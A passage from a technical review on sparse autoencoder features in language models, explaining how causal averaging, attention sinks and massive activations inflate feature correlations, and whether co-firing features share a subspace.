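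Sun and colleagues also found that features that fire often tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An SAE feature's activation can't be negative, so the SAE uses one feature for each direction along a line. The two features belong in the same group even though they should rarely fire on the same token, much like features that tile a circle.

Other position features fire at one kind of place in the text. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes one that fires at the start of sentences regardless of the word, for example on "Every", "Fred" and "Buy". The paper's new type of SAE and a standard SAE both learned this feature, and the two versions fired on largely the same tokens. Any other feature that is more common at the start of sentences than elsewhere will have a raised co-activation ratio with it.

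The SAE can also add a position effect of its own. In Luo and colleagues' Persistent SAE, every feature's running average starts at zero at the beginning of a sequence. A feature with λ = 0.918 that receives a constant input of 1 has a state of 0.08 after one token, 0.57 after ten and 0.90 after 27. Slow features therefore all tend to rise together early in each sequence, whatever they represent. Discarding the first 50 or so tokens would remove most of this effect for a feature with λ = 0.918.

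Averaging over a whole turn, as in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, smooths out the effect of position within the turn, but the average still depends on the turn's length because longer turns include later positions. This may be one reason the unexpected features in the previous section's preference data followed the length of the reply.

### Why a running mean of noise is slow

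So far, position has shifted the average activation. Causal masking also creates slowness directly, even when the average is the same at every position. Take a head that gives equal weight to the current token and all earlier ones, and suppose that the values it reads are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Its output along any one direction is a running mean:

M(t) = [v(1) + v(2) + … + v(t)] / t

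The variance of M(t) is 1/t. The means at positions t and t + k share their first t values. Each shared value contributes 1/t × 1/(t + k) to the covariance, so the covariance is 1/(t + k). Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

correlation = [1/(t + k)] / √[1/t × 1/(t + k)] = √(t / (t + k))

The correlation is 0.995 between positions 100 and 101, and still 0.71 between positions 100 and 200. The output changes slowly even though the inputs have no structure. At position 100, the output's average squared change to the next token is 1% of its variance, compared with 200% for the input noise.

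An SAE feature whose direction picks up this output will look persistent, so a researcher who took slow change across tokens as a sign of meaning would keep it.

### What running means do to the grouping measures

Now take two such running means, computed from Gaussian values that are independent of each other. Their Pearson correlation over many texts is zero, but their energies are correlated, because both means have a large variance at early positions and a small one later. This is the mechanism from the first section in which two independent signals share a random scale σ, except that here σ² is 1/t. Pooled over positions, the correlation between the squares is

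(E[1/t²] − E[1/t]²) / (3E[1/t²] − E[1/t]²)

The factor of 3 comes from the fourth moment of a Gaussian. Over positions 1 to 100, E[1/t] is 0.0519 and E[1/t²] is 0.0163, which gives a correlation of 0.29, even though the correlation at any single position is zero.

Position also affects co-activation. Suppose each of two features fires when its running mean exceeds 0.3. Each feature's probability of firing is 0.38 at the first token, 0.07 at the 25th and 0.001 at the 100th, so nearly all joint firing happens early.

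| Measure | Positions 1 to 100 | Positions 11 to 100 | Independent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowness of each running mean | 0.19 | 0.036 | 2 |
| Pearson correlation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation between energies | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Co-activation ratio | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1 |

Dropping the first ten tokens halves the energy correlation, but it lowers the co-activation ratio only slightly and makes the signals look even slower. Subtracting each position's mean, a natural control, would have no effect here because those means are already zero and only the variance changes with position.

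The Pearson correlation between two independent running means is zero only when a researcher pools many texts. Within one text of 100 tokens, the magnitude of their covariance is typically about 0.57 times their average variance, compared with 0.10 for independent noise. Its sign varies between texts, so it cancels in a large pool. It doesn't cancel when a researcher studies a single long text, or averages the absolute values of correlations computed separately for each text.

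### Where real attention departs from a plain average

Trained heads don't weight all earlier tokens equally. Suppose the attention scores are independent and Gaussian with variance s². The variance of the output at a late position t is then about e^(s²)/t, so it still shrinks with position but is e^(s²) times larger than under equal weighting. In the untrained network that Chi and colleagues analysed, s² is only 0.0079, which raises the variance by less than 1%. *LEDiT* (2025), which develops an image generator without position encodings, proves that the variance still depends on position when the scores are random instead of nearly equal.

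Whether the output still changes slowly across positions depends on why the weights are uneven. If each query favours different tokens, the correlation between positions t and t + k falls to about e^(−s²)√(t/(t + k)). With s = 1, the correlation between positions 100 and 101 is 0.37, compared with 0.995 for even weights. But if every later query gives high weight to the same tokens, neighbouring outputs still average mostly the same values, and the correlation stays close to √(t/(t + k)).

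A head that averages equally over only the last 20 tokens still has a slow output, with a slowness of 0.1, but the output's variance is constant from the 20th token on, and the energies of two such averages are uncorrelated. Local heads seem to be common. Song and Zhong report that in more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, the position part of the attention score favours the current token at over 80% of positions.

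Normalisation also affects how strongly position makes features vary together, because a transformer rescales the residual stream before passing it to each layer. In the network analysed by Chi and colleagues, the averaged part has 236/m times the variance of the token's own vector at position m. After rescaling, its share of the total variance is 236/(236 + m), which falls only from 99.6% to 70% over the first 100 positions. The energy correlation between two directions of the averaged part would then be about 0.005 instead of 0.29. SAEs on the residual stream usually take their input before this rescaling, so they could show a strong link between features that is almost absent from the next layer's input. The balance between the two parts is different in a trained model, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

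In experiments on trained models, the effect weakens with depth. Chi and colleagues trained a model without position encodings and found near-uniform attention and shrinking variance in the lowest layer, but not in the higher ones. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, measured how often a token's vector is more similar to that of the nearer of two earlier tokens. By chance this would happen half the time. In untrained six-layer models, it happened at least 99% of the time in the last layer. In models trained on tasks such as adding or reversing numbers, the figure was at least 96% after the second layer and 76% to 85% after the last. These models had only about 11 million parameters and read very short inputs, so the numbers may not hold for a large language model.

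Real values aren't independent either, partly because they share the document-level signals described in the previous section. Suppose each value has a part that is constant within the text, with variance 0.01, and a part that varies independently at each token, with variance 1. After t tokens, the running mean has variance 0.01 + 1/t. The constant part makes up 1% of a single value's variance, but half of the running mean's variance at position 100 and 91% at position 1,000. An averaging head therefore makes a faint topic signal clearer as the text goes on. Two features that depend on this signal will be more strongly correlated late in a text than early, though what they represent has not changed.

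### Measurements in real activations

Lubana and colleagues measured how activation statistics change along a text in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They report that activations occupy more dimensions at later positions, that their similarity to earlier activations depends on position, and that the context accounts for up to 80% of their variance. Causal masking could produce part of each result, though the researchers interpret all three as signs of the rich structure of language.

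They estimated how many dimensions the activations at a position occupy by taking activations at that position from many texts and computing the inverse of the average squared cosine similarity between pairs. Vectors spread evenly over 50 dimensions would score 50. The score rose steadily with position but was nearly constant when they shuffled the positions within each text, which confirms that the rise depends on position.

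The rise could occur even if later tokens carry no more concepts than earlier ones, because the measure doesn't subtract the average activation first. If a component common to all texts makes up half of each activation's squared length, the score can't exceed 4. If it makes up a tenth, the score can reach almost 100. Activations near the start of a text have little context to make them differ, so they plausibly share a large common component. As that component's share shrinks at later positions, the score would rise even if the rest of the activation kept the same number of dimensions. Subtracting the mean activation at each position and repeating the measurement would show how much of the rise remains.

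For the second result, Lubana and colleagues compared each activation with those 5 to 20 tokens earlier. A running mean of noise also gives similarities that depend on position. At a distance of 20 tokens, the formula above gives 0.45 at position 25, 0.89 at position 100 and 0.98 at position 500. Their surrogate replaces the similarities at each distance with their average, which makes them constant along the text. It shows how a stationary signal would behave, but not what an untrained transformer or a transformer reading random tokens would produce.

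If a feature's mean or variance changes with position in the text, its slowness score depends on which positions the researcher sampled, as it did in the table of running means.

The 80% figure comes from projecting an activation onto the space spanned by the 500 activations before it. The researchers first subtracted the average activation at that position, so the position mean doesn't explain the figure. Their plot includes a baseline, and the number of dimensions gives another. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so a random 500-dimensional subspace captures 500/2,304, or about 22%, of the variance of a vector with no preferred direction. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the share is about 12%.

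Even 22% is probably too low a baseline. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so 500 activations from an unrelated text would also cover many of the directions that matter. Subtracting the unrelated text's result from 80% would give the part due to this particular context.

The projection also uses up to 500 coefficients fitted to the activation it is supposed to explain, so it is not a prediction. When Lubana and colleagues trained a module to predict activations from context alone, it explained 29% of the variance on stories, 33% on code and 40% on web text. These figures are still large, and they are a fairer estimate of how much the context determines.

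### Context that outlasts its text

Averaging over earlier tokens should also keep features active after the text that activated them ends. If a new text begins after 100 tokens, an average that weights all tokens so far equally still gives the old text half the weight 100 tokens into the new one, and a fifth 400 tokens in.

Bhalla and colleagues saw something like this with a Temporal SAE on Gemma-2-2B. They joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an encyclopedia article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question, and plotted the SAE's eight most active features. Most features switched at the boundaries between texts, but some kept firing in later, unrelated texts. They suggest that the model may retain past context and that their SAE makes this visible.

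Because the SAE has no memory, whatever kept these features active was in the transformer's activations. It could be context carried over from earlier text, or a response to the new text, since labels such as "technical terms and academic writing" might fit more than one of the four. Running the later text on its own would distinguish the two, because only a response to the new text would remain. The evidence is one plot of one sequence, so it doesn't show how often features leak or for how long.

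If features often leak from one document into the next, this affects any statistic computed on sequences that contain several documents, a common way to prepare training data. For example, when a nineteenth-century letter follows a biology text, a biology feature that stays active into the letter will fire alongside features for nineteenth-century correspondence because of the order in which the texts were joined.

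Carried context can be a real and useful signal that the model represents, rather than just a confound. Most of a model's task is keeping track of what came before, and averaging over earlier tokens is a sensible way to estimate the topic. Haviv and colleagues found that shuffling the tokens before a randomly chosen token raised the model's loss on that token from about 4 to 11, so models depend on information about order. Luo and colleagues report that intervening on slow features changes the verdicts of a model that monitors for prompt injection.

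Two features can both carry real information from earlier in the text and affect the output without being coordinates of one variable, so these properties aren't evidence for a subspace group. Such features can vary together because the same attention heads move their information, or because both become clearer as attention averages over more tokens. Testing whether the model uses each feature won't detect this, because the model uses both.

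The strongest evidence that carried context is real comes from a different kind of feature. Sun and colleagues found pairs of opposite features in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B that stay active over long stretches and switch when the text changes subject. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When the researchers pushed the model towards one feature in a pair, a judging model often rated the continuation as moving towards the idea that feature had marked in that text. The judging model rated 53% to 80% of continuations as unclear when it compared them with examples from other texts, but only 2% to 5% when the examples came from the same text.

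The researchers suggest that such a pair works like a register, a slot that holds whichever idea is current, though they can't rule out that it has a general, hard-to-describe meaning. If they are right, the pair is one object with one dimension, and the features that vary with it will differ from text to text. Pooling many texts would average out these correlations, while using a single text about casinos would make the pair look like part of a group of casino features.

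## How attention sinks and massive activations inflate correlations

Averaging over earlier tokens creates fairly weak correlations between features, spread over many positions. A single token in each text, usually the first, can create a much stronger correlation, because many transformers give it an activation vector around a hundred times as long as an ordinary one. Two features that both respond to this vector will correlate strongly, whatever they do in the rest of the text.

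### Two linked phenomena

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that the largest single entry in LLaMA2-7B's residual stream activations was about 2,600, while the median magnitude was 0.2. They call a value a massive activation if it exceeds 100 and is around 1,000 or more times the median. LLaMA2-7B had at most four massive activations in a text, all in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. These values appeared abruptly in the output of layer 2, stayed nearly constant until layer 30, and then faded.

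Massive activations occur in fixed dimensions within each model, but the dimensions and the affected tokens vary between models. In GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B, only the first token has massive activations. In Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-70B, they also occur at delimiters such as commas and full stops, and at some words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" or "of".

The tokens with massive activations are usually also attention sinks. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so it has to attend to something even when no earlier token is relevant. From the layer after the massive activations appear, most of the attention weight goes to the tokens that have them.

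These values barely depend on the text. Across 100 sequences, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Setting the four values to zero cut the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%. But setting them to their averages changed almost nothing, so the model depends on them as constants.

### How one token becomes extreme

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trace the effect back to causal masking. The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text. In the models they studied, these maps push the first token towards one particular direction, s. An early feed-forward block then amplifies whatever lies along s:

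output in dimension k ≈ λₖ (s · h)²

Here h is the block's normalised input, and λₖ is very large for a few dimensions. Those dimensions share the direction s, so they jump together in nearly fixed proportions. In all seven models tested, over 98% of the vocabulary produced the jump when placed first. Full stops and newlines can reach the same direction because, in early layers, they attend mainly to themselves, much like the first token, which can attend only to itself.

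After massive activations appear, later blocks add little to the affected dimensions until one or more blocks near the end cancel the large values. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks (two per layer), the values jump at block 14, and blocks 70 and 72 reverse the jump.

Normalisation then turns the massive activation into a sink. Before each attention block, the model rescales the activation vector to a fixed length, which leaves every entry near zero except the few huge ones. The rescaled vector is almost the same in every text, so it produces almost the same key, and a head can learn queries that match it.

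Two other papers locate the jump more narrowly. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places it at layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, where the learned weights of the normalisation step enlarge the first token more than the others and the feed-forward block multiplies the difference. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces it to one entry of the feed-forward block's input. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, entry 894 was 8.8 for the first token of an example text, while all other entries were below 2 in magnitude. Random input vectors produced massive activations if their largest value was in entry 894, but not if it was in entry 0 or 1742. The paper identifies such an entry in all six models it examines.

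These accounts disagree on the details. The formula above assumes that the block's activation function passes its input through almost unchanged. Mao and colleagues found this roughly true in only one of their six models, LLaMA-2-7B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the cosine similarity between the function's input and output was only 0.23. But Mao and colleagues' formula is also quadratic, and a direction s that lay almost entirely along one entry would fit both descriptions. The accounts also differ on the number of layers, since Sun, Canziani and colleagues found two amplifying blocks in Qwen2.5 7B, not one.

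A more important disagreement is whether massive activations cause sinks. Shi and colleagues treat sinks as a consequence of massive activations. When Mao and colleagues forced entry 894 to a strongly negative value, the massive activations disappeared, and the share of attention on the first token in the next layer fell from 0.89 to 0.46. The effect was large, but about half the attention remained. Sun, Canziani and colleagues separated sinks from massive activations by training 7-billion-parameter models with different designs.

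| Design | Heads with a sink | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Element-wise squashing instead of normalisation | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| A gate on each head, set by the current activation | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
| Standard, trained only on predictions after position 1,024 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

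Sinks can therefore form without massive activations, although in standard models they seem to depend on them. Gating removes most of both without raising perplexity. Training only on long contexts reduces sinks but makes the largest activation ten times larger. Activation size matters more than attention when correlating features, so a model with few sinks may still have inflated correlations.

Other attempts have targeted the sink directly. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports testing a learnable sink, an extra slot that can absorb unused attention. The first token still remained the main sink in several heads, and the final design omits the slot. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that training GPT-2 further for sparse attention reduced its attention to the first token to about zero from layer 5 onward.

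### One token in 512

Suppose the projections of the activations onto two features' directions are independent, with variance 1, except that both are 100 higher on the first token of every 512-token text. The shared jump adds 100² × (1/512) × (511/512) = 19.5 to the covariance and to each variance, so

correlation = 19.5 / (1 + 19.5) = 0.95

A jump of 100 standard deviations is realistic. In LLaMA2-7B, two entries of about 2,600 and 1,500 give the activation a length of about 3,000. Its projection onto a typical direction in the 4,096-dimensional space has a size of about 3,000/√4,096, or 47. Ordinary entries have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the jump is nearly 100 standard deviations. The jump is negative for about half of all directions, and two directions whose jumps have opposite signs would have a correlation of −0.95.

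The table shows the same calculation for other measures. The last column represents delimiters as a smaller jump on one token in 25, assuming no two delimiters are adjacent.

| Measure | No jump | +100 on the first of 512 tokens | +10 on one token in 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation of two independent signals | 0 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Correlation between their energies | 0 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
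| Slowness of pure noise | 2 | 1.05 | 2.07 |
| Slowness of a signal that would otherwise score 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.96 | 1.67 |
| Variance of ten independent signals along their main component | 10% | 96% | 81% |

A massive activation at the first token inflates correlations between features, but it hides slow features. Nearly all the variance comes from that one token, so a slow signal and pure noise get almost the same slowness score.

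The last row matters for the principal-component check that Bhalla, Fel and colleagues apply to candidate groups, because ten unrelated features would easily pass it if they shared a jump at the first token.

Recording only whether each feature fires doesn't solve the problem. If two features fire only on the first token of 512-token texts, each fires with probability 1/512, and the probability that both fire is also 1/512. Their co-activation ratio is (1/512) / (1/512)² = 512. With 1,024-token texts it would be 1,024, so the ratio reflects only the length of the texts. The ratio is inflated less, but still inflated, for features that also fire elsewhere. If both always fire on the first token and fire independently on 1% of the others, the ratio is about 14, more than twice that of the drug-name and body-part features in the medical example.

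### A few directions dominate

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) described a related problem in *All Bark and No Bite*, before massive activations had a name. They split the cosine similarity between pairs of tokens into contributions from each dimension. In the last layer of GPT-2, three of the 768 dimensions accounted for 97% of the average similarity. When they removed a single dimension from one layer of BERT, the new similarities explained under 5% of the variance in the old ones. These "rogue dimensions" correlated strongly with position and punctuation but did not dominate the models' predictions. Rescaling every dimension to mean 0 and variance 1 made the similarities match human judgements of word meaning more closely.

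Rogue dimensions and massive activations overlap but are not identical. A rogue dimension can be far from zero at every token, but Pearson correlation subtracts the mean, which removes this constant offset. A massive activation is large at only a few tokens, so subtracting the mean does not remove the spike.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on how much one token can dominate the activations in a text. If M is the squared length of the first token's activation and R is the total squared length of all the others, at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length lies along a single direction. When the first of 512 tokens has an activation 100 times as long as each of the others, that share is at least 10,000/10,511, or about 95%.

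To test the cause, they also removed the first feed-forward block's contribution to the first token in Llama 3 8B. That token's activation then stayed within about twice the length of other tokens' activations, the activations no longer collapsed towards one direction, and the sinks disappeared.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect in ten models and found that the first principal component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance at the middle layer. They cut their texts to at most 128 tokens, which makes first tokens more common than in longer contexts. The two Gemma 2 models had the lowest shares, perhaps because Gemma 2 also normalises each block's output. The share can also depend heavily on the layer. In Pythia-1.4B, it fell from about 93% at the middle layer to 11% at the last.

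Delisle and Tan then trained SAEs on these activations. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active features were partly aligned with the first component. Such features would look like an excellent group because they fire on the same tokens and jointly reconstruct one thing. In Llama-3.1-8B, 62 of them fire almost exclusively at the first token, the case where the co-activation ratio equals the text length.

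But the SAE could divide up the component in endlessly many ways, and each training run finds a different one, so almost none of the features in this group would appear in another SAE. When Delisle and Tan retrained with another random seed, only 0% to 2.6% of the partly aligned features recurred, compared with roughly half to two thirds of all features in most models.

The features' directions are also largely perpendicular to the component, and these perpendicular parts cancel when the features fire together. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the squared lengths of the perpendicular parts added up to 457 times the squared length of their sum. Cancellation on this scale requires the activations to rise and fall together, so the SAE's reconstruction objective produces the correlation. SAEs that penalise the sum of activations largely avoid this instability, because the penalty favours features aligned with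 the component.

### Why delimiters are worse than the first token

Leaving out the first token is enough to deal with massive activations in some models, but not all. In Llama-3.1-8B, dropping that token reduced the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stayed at 99.7%, so other tokens must also carry massive activations.

The position of those tokens depends on the text and on preprocessing. In LLaMA2-7B, they appear at the first full stop or newline, which might be the eighth token in one text and the fortieth in another. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) found that Mistral-7B's massive activations occur on the first full stop of an example text, but move to the beginning-of-sequence token if one is added at the start. Two researchers could therefore get different correlations from the same model and text because only one added this token.

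Jumps at delimiters inflate correlations more when they occur more often. In the table, a jump of only 10 produced a correlation of 0.79 because it occurred on one token in 25. The same jump on one token in 512 would produce 0.16. How often such jumps recur depends on the model. In Mixtral-8x7B they occur mostly in the early part of a 4,096-token text, so one in 25 is probably too high a rate for a long document.

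Lists, code and dialogue contain more newlines and punctuation than ordinary prose, so features that jump at delimiters will be more active in some documents than in others. These features will also rise together within each document. Subtracting document means removes only the differences between documents. Massive activations may also partly explain why the slower features in Luo and colleagues' SAEs fired more often at punctuation and conjunctions.

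Direction may identify sink tokens better than position does. In *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs*, Cappellazzo, Petridis and colleagues (2025) found that later sink tokens pointed in nearly the same direction as the first token. Rotating these tokens away from the first token's direction removed both the sinks and the massive activations, and rotating an ordinary token towards it created both. Searching for tokens in this direction could still miss some sinks. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that certain models also have sinks of a fundamentally different kind.

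### What SAE training does about it

There is no standard way to handle attention sinks and massive activations. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) describes SAE training that leaves out the special tokens at the start and end of each text. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 centre and normalise each activation separately, which removes differences in length. For Qwen Scope, a public set of SAEs, the developers discarded activations of extreme length but did not publish the cutoff. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) standardises activations using the mean and standard deviation of a sample. Dividing all activations by the same number would leave the first token as dominant as before, whereas scaling each dimension separately would shrink the dimensions with massive activations.

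Delisle and Tan compared released SAEs by dividing the unexplained share of variance outside the first component by the unexplained share overall. A ratio near 1 means the first component does not distort the score. The median was 1.02 to 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs, 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, and 98.8 for Qwen Scope. When they removed the roughly 0.8% of tokens with extreme activations from the test data, Qwen Scope's ratio fell to about 1.03. Filtering during training therefore isn't enough by itself, because if a researcher computes correlations on unfiltered text, the SAE has to encode tokens unlike any it was trained on.

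Temporal methods have an additional weakness if the first token stays in the data. Bhalla and colleagues' smoothness score divides a feature's jump by the change in the model's activation, which is about 3,000 between the first and second tokens in LLaMA2-7B. A feature that dropped from 100 to zero between those tokens and stayed there would score 0.03. It would count as smoother than the high-level features on Pythia and Gemma, with reported scores of 0.09 to 0.10, even though it fired for only one token.

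Activation length can also inflate correlations on tokens that aren't sinks. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, point out that an ordinary SAE scores each feature by the activation's length times its alignment with the feature. Doubling the length therefore doubles every score, and unrelated features can cross their thresholds together. Length here is the shared random scale σ from the first section. They trained SAEs on Qwen3-8B with a score that learns how much weight to give length, and the learned weight was much lower than in the ordinary score. The ordinary SAE's features that had no counterpart in the new SAE fired 22 times more on the longest quarter of activations than on the shortest.

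Most of that length has little effect on the model, because normalisation removes it. Swapping the directions of two tokens' activations changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping their lengths. The new score also raised the average accuracy of single-feature probes from 0.67 to 0.81. It did not raise accuracy on sentiment, where length seems to carry useful information.

### A working group without a meaning

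Sinks serve a function in the model, so a group of sink features is not necessarily an artefact. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe attending to the first token as an approximate "no-op", because its value vector is close to zero and the head adds almost nothing. Sun, Canziani and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their gating experiment, where sinks nearly vanished once each head had a gate that could turn off its output. *BOS Summary* (2026), which studies models that combine images and text, also cites work arguing that the sink encodes global information.

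Interventions support the claim that trained models need sinks. When Shi and colleagues removed 10% of the dimensions of the first token's input to attention in Qwen3-4B, the average score on five benchmarks rose from 64.4 to 64.9, but removing all of them cut it to 37.9. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) adds that a feature can change how much attention a position attracts without corresponding to any recognisable token. Such a feature has a function even if nobody can tell what it does by reading the texts where it fires.

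The features that reconstruct the dominant component also matter as a set. When Delisle and Tan removed the contributions of the 141 features most aligned with it in Qwen-2.5-7B, the model's loss rose by an enormous 7.7 nats per token. Removing only the parts of those contributions along the component raised the loss by 6.1, and removing only the rest raised it by 0.7. The group is real in the sense that its members jointly maintain something the model depends on, but that something is a single dimension whose value is nearly the same in every text. Ranking candidate groups by how much their removal raises the loss would probably put this one near the top, although it does little more than mark the first token and a few delimiters.

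## Whether features that occur together share a subspace

Even after a researcher removes the effects of topic, position, attention sinks and the other confounds described so far, two features may still fire together far more often than chance. They then depend on each other in some way, but their decoder directions may be perpendicular. Features can also share a plane without ever firing together.

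### A plane whose features never fire together

Take seven weekday features arranged around a circle, each firing on one token in 1,000. No token names both Tuesday and Wednesday, so the probability that both fire is zero and

correlation = (0 − 0.001²) / (0.001 × 0.999) ≈ −0.001

A search for high correlations would discard all 21 pairs of weekday features. A search for strongly negative correlations would also miss them, because two features this rare can't have a correlation below −0.001. The exclusion looks strong only among tokens that name a weekday, where each feature fires one time in seven and the correlation is −0.17. Selecting those tokens requires already knowing the group.

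The co-activation ratio of each pair is 0, which looks more promising. But in a sample of two million tokens, two independent features this rare would fire together only twice on average, and about 13% of such pairs would never do so. A larger sample would solve that problem, but a worse one is that almost all features that respond to a single word, such as one for "photosynthesis", also never fire with the Tuesday feature. A ratio of 0 therefore hardly narrows down which features share a plane.

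The obvious remedy is to compare features over a wider window of tokens. Suppose diaries, timetables and similar texts make up 10% of a corpus, and each weekday feature fires on 1% of the tokens in those texts and nowhere else, as does a feature for "appointment". A feature for capital letters fires on 10% of tokens in every kind of text, including every weekday name. The table compares each feature with the Tuesday feature, first on the same token and then within 16 tokens on either side.

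| Feature paired with Tuesday | In the weekday plane? | Correlation, same token | Co-activation ratio, same token | Co-activation ratio, within 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | Yes | −0.001 | 0 | 9.7 |
| "Appointment" | No | −0.001 | 0 | 9.7 |
| Capital letters | No | 0.09 | 10 | 1.3 |
| A word equally rare, spread evenly over all texts | No | −0.001 | 0 | 0.97 |

Using a window adds the Wednesday feature to the group, but it also adds the "appointment" feature with the same score. The same-token measures pick out only the capital-letter feature, which represents something else.

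Hierarchies of concepts may produce both failures at once. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier work by Park and colleagues, which found that a parent concept and its child tend to occupy perpendicular subspaces, while concepts at the same level often overlap. For example, a feature for animals should fire whenever a feature for dogs does, because every dog is an animal, but the two features would be perpendicular. The dog feature would instead share a subspace with a feature for cats, though the two would seldom fire on the same token. If this is common, ranking pairs of features by how often they fire together would nearly reverse the correct order.

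### Why co-firing features might be perpendicular

A language model seems to represent far more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. The feature directions then can't all be perpendicular, so reading one feature also picks up some of the others, which is called interference. The geometry that a model learns depends on how much each overlap increases the model's loss.

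*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied the reconstruction error of small networks that compress a list of features f into a few dimensions and then try to recover it. Each network multiplies f by a matrix W, whose columns are the feature directions, and reconstructs it as ReLU(WᵀWf + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

A simple case shows why dependence matters. Let two features have directions of length 1 with dot product c, let each be either 0 or 1, and set the bias b to zero. If only the first feature fires, the network reads the second as ReLU(c) when it should read 0. If both fire, it reads each as 1 + c when it should read 1. (For c above −1, ReLU has no effect here.) The squared errors are

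one fires: max(c, 0)²

both fire: 2c²

Features that always fire together incur only the second error, which is smallest at c = 0, so they should be perpendicular. Features that never fire together incur only the first error, which is zero when c ≤ 0, so they can share a single dimension without error by pointing in opposite directions.

The trained networks mostly followed this pattern. With four features and two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that the features in a pair became perpendicular if they fired together and opposite if they were mutually exclusive. They then trained a larger network with ten dimensions and two sets of ten features, where each set switched on and off as a group. The directions within each set were almost perpendicular.

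This larger network is a bad case for grouping. Co-firing would recover the two sets perfectly, but each set's ten perpendicular directions span all ten dimensions, so neither set has a subspace of its own. The researchers were more hopeful, suggesting that texts of one kind might activate features that hardly interfere with each other, so that standard tools such as principal component analysis could be trusted there. That would help describe the activations, but it would not make the features in such a text one object.

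Features can have perpendicular directions only if there are enough dimensions. When Elhage and colleagues put three pairs of co-firing features into two dimensions, the features in each pair lay side by side. The pairs began to merge as features fired more often. None had merged when features were active in 5% of samples or fewer, but all three had when features were active in 25% to 50%. The features in a merged pair share one direction, which preserves their sum but not their difference.

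### When co-occurring words end up close together

Merging two features can be a good solution if the difference between them carries little information. Suppose two words always appear together in a text, and the network only has to record whether they are present. Two perpendicular directions of length 1 do this exactly, with a total squared weight of 2. Giving both words the same direction with squared length ½ is also exact, and the total squared weight is only 1. The overlap is useful here because each reading gets half its value from its own word and half from the other.

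Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, call this constructive interference and argue that realistic text favours it. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out common function words, and recorded which ones appeared in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs. They then trained the same kind of network as Elhage and colleagues on about 1.6 million of these records. For word i, whose direction is wᵢ, the reconstruction is

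f̂ᵢ = ReLU( |wᵢ|²fᵢ + Iᵢ + bᵢ ), where Iᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ

The first term is the word's own signal and Iᵢ is the interference from all the other words. Without the ReLU, the best solution with m dimensions is to project the data, after subtracting its mean, onto its m leading principal components. Write εᵢ for the part of fᵢ that the projection misses. Rearranging the formula gives

Iᵢ = (1 − |wᵢ|²)fᵢ − εᵢ

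If the data lie exactly in m dimensions, εᵢ is zero and the interference supplies exactly the part of the word's value that its own signal lacks. For twelve months placed evenly around a circle in a plane, |wᵢ|² is 1/6, so each month gets a sixth of its value from itself and five sixths from the other eleven. But the same network would be badly wrong on a text that broke the usual pattern. If December appeared alone, the network would output only 1/6 for December, and 0.14 each for November and January.

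Prieto and colleagues identify two conditions that favour this solution. One is a tight bottleneck, which leaves too few dimensions to separate the words. The other is weight decay, a common training penalty on the size of the weights. Filtering interference with a ReLU requires about one unit of squared weight per word, whereas the projection requires one unit per dimension. With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 and 1,000.

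Their clearest demonstration changed only the number of dimensions. They generated data for twelve artificial months, in which neighbouring months tended to occur together. The network arranged the months in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, in opposite pairs when it had six to ten, and perpendicular to each other when it had twelve. The co-occurrence statistics were identical in every case, so no measure computed from them could be used to tell which arrangement a network had learned.

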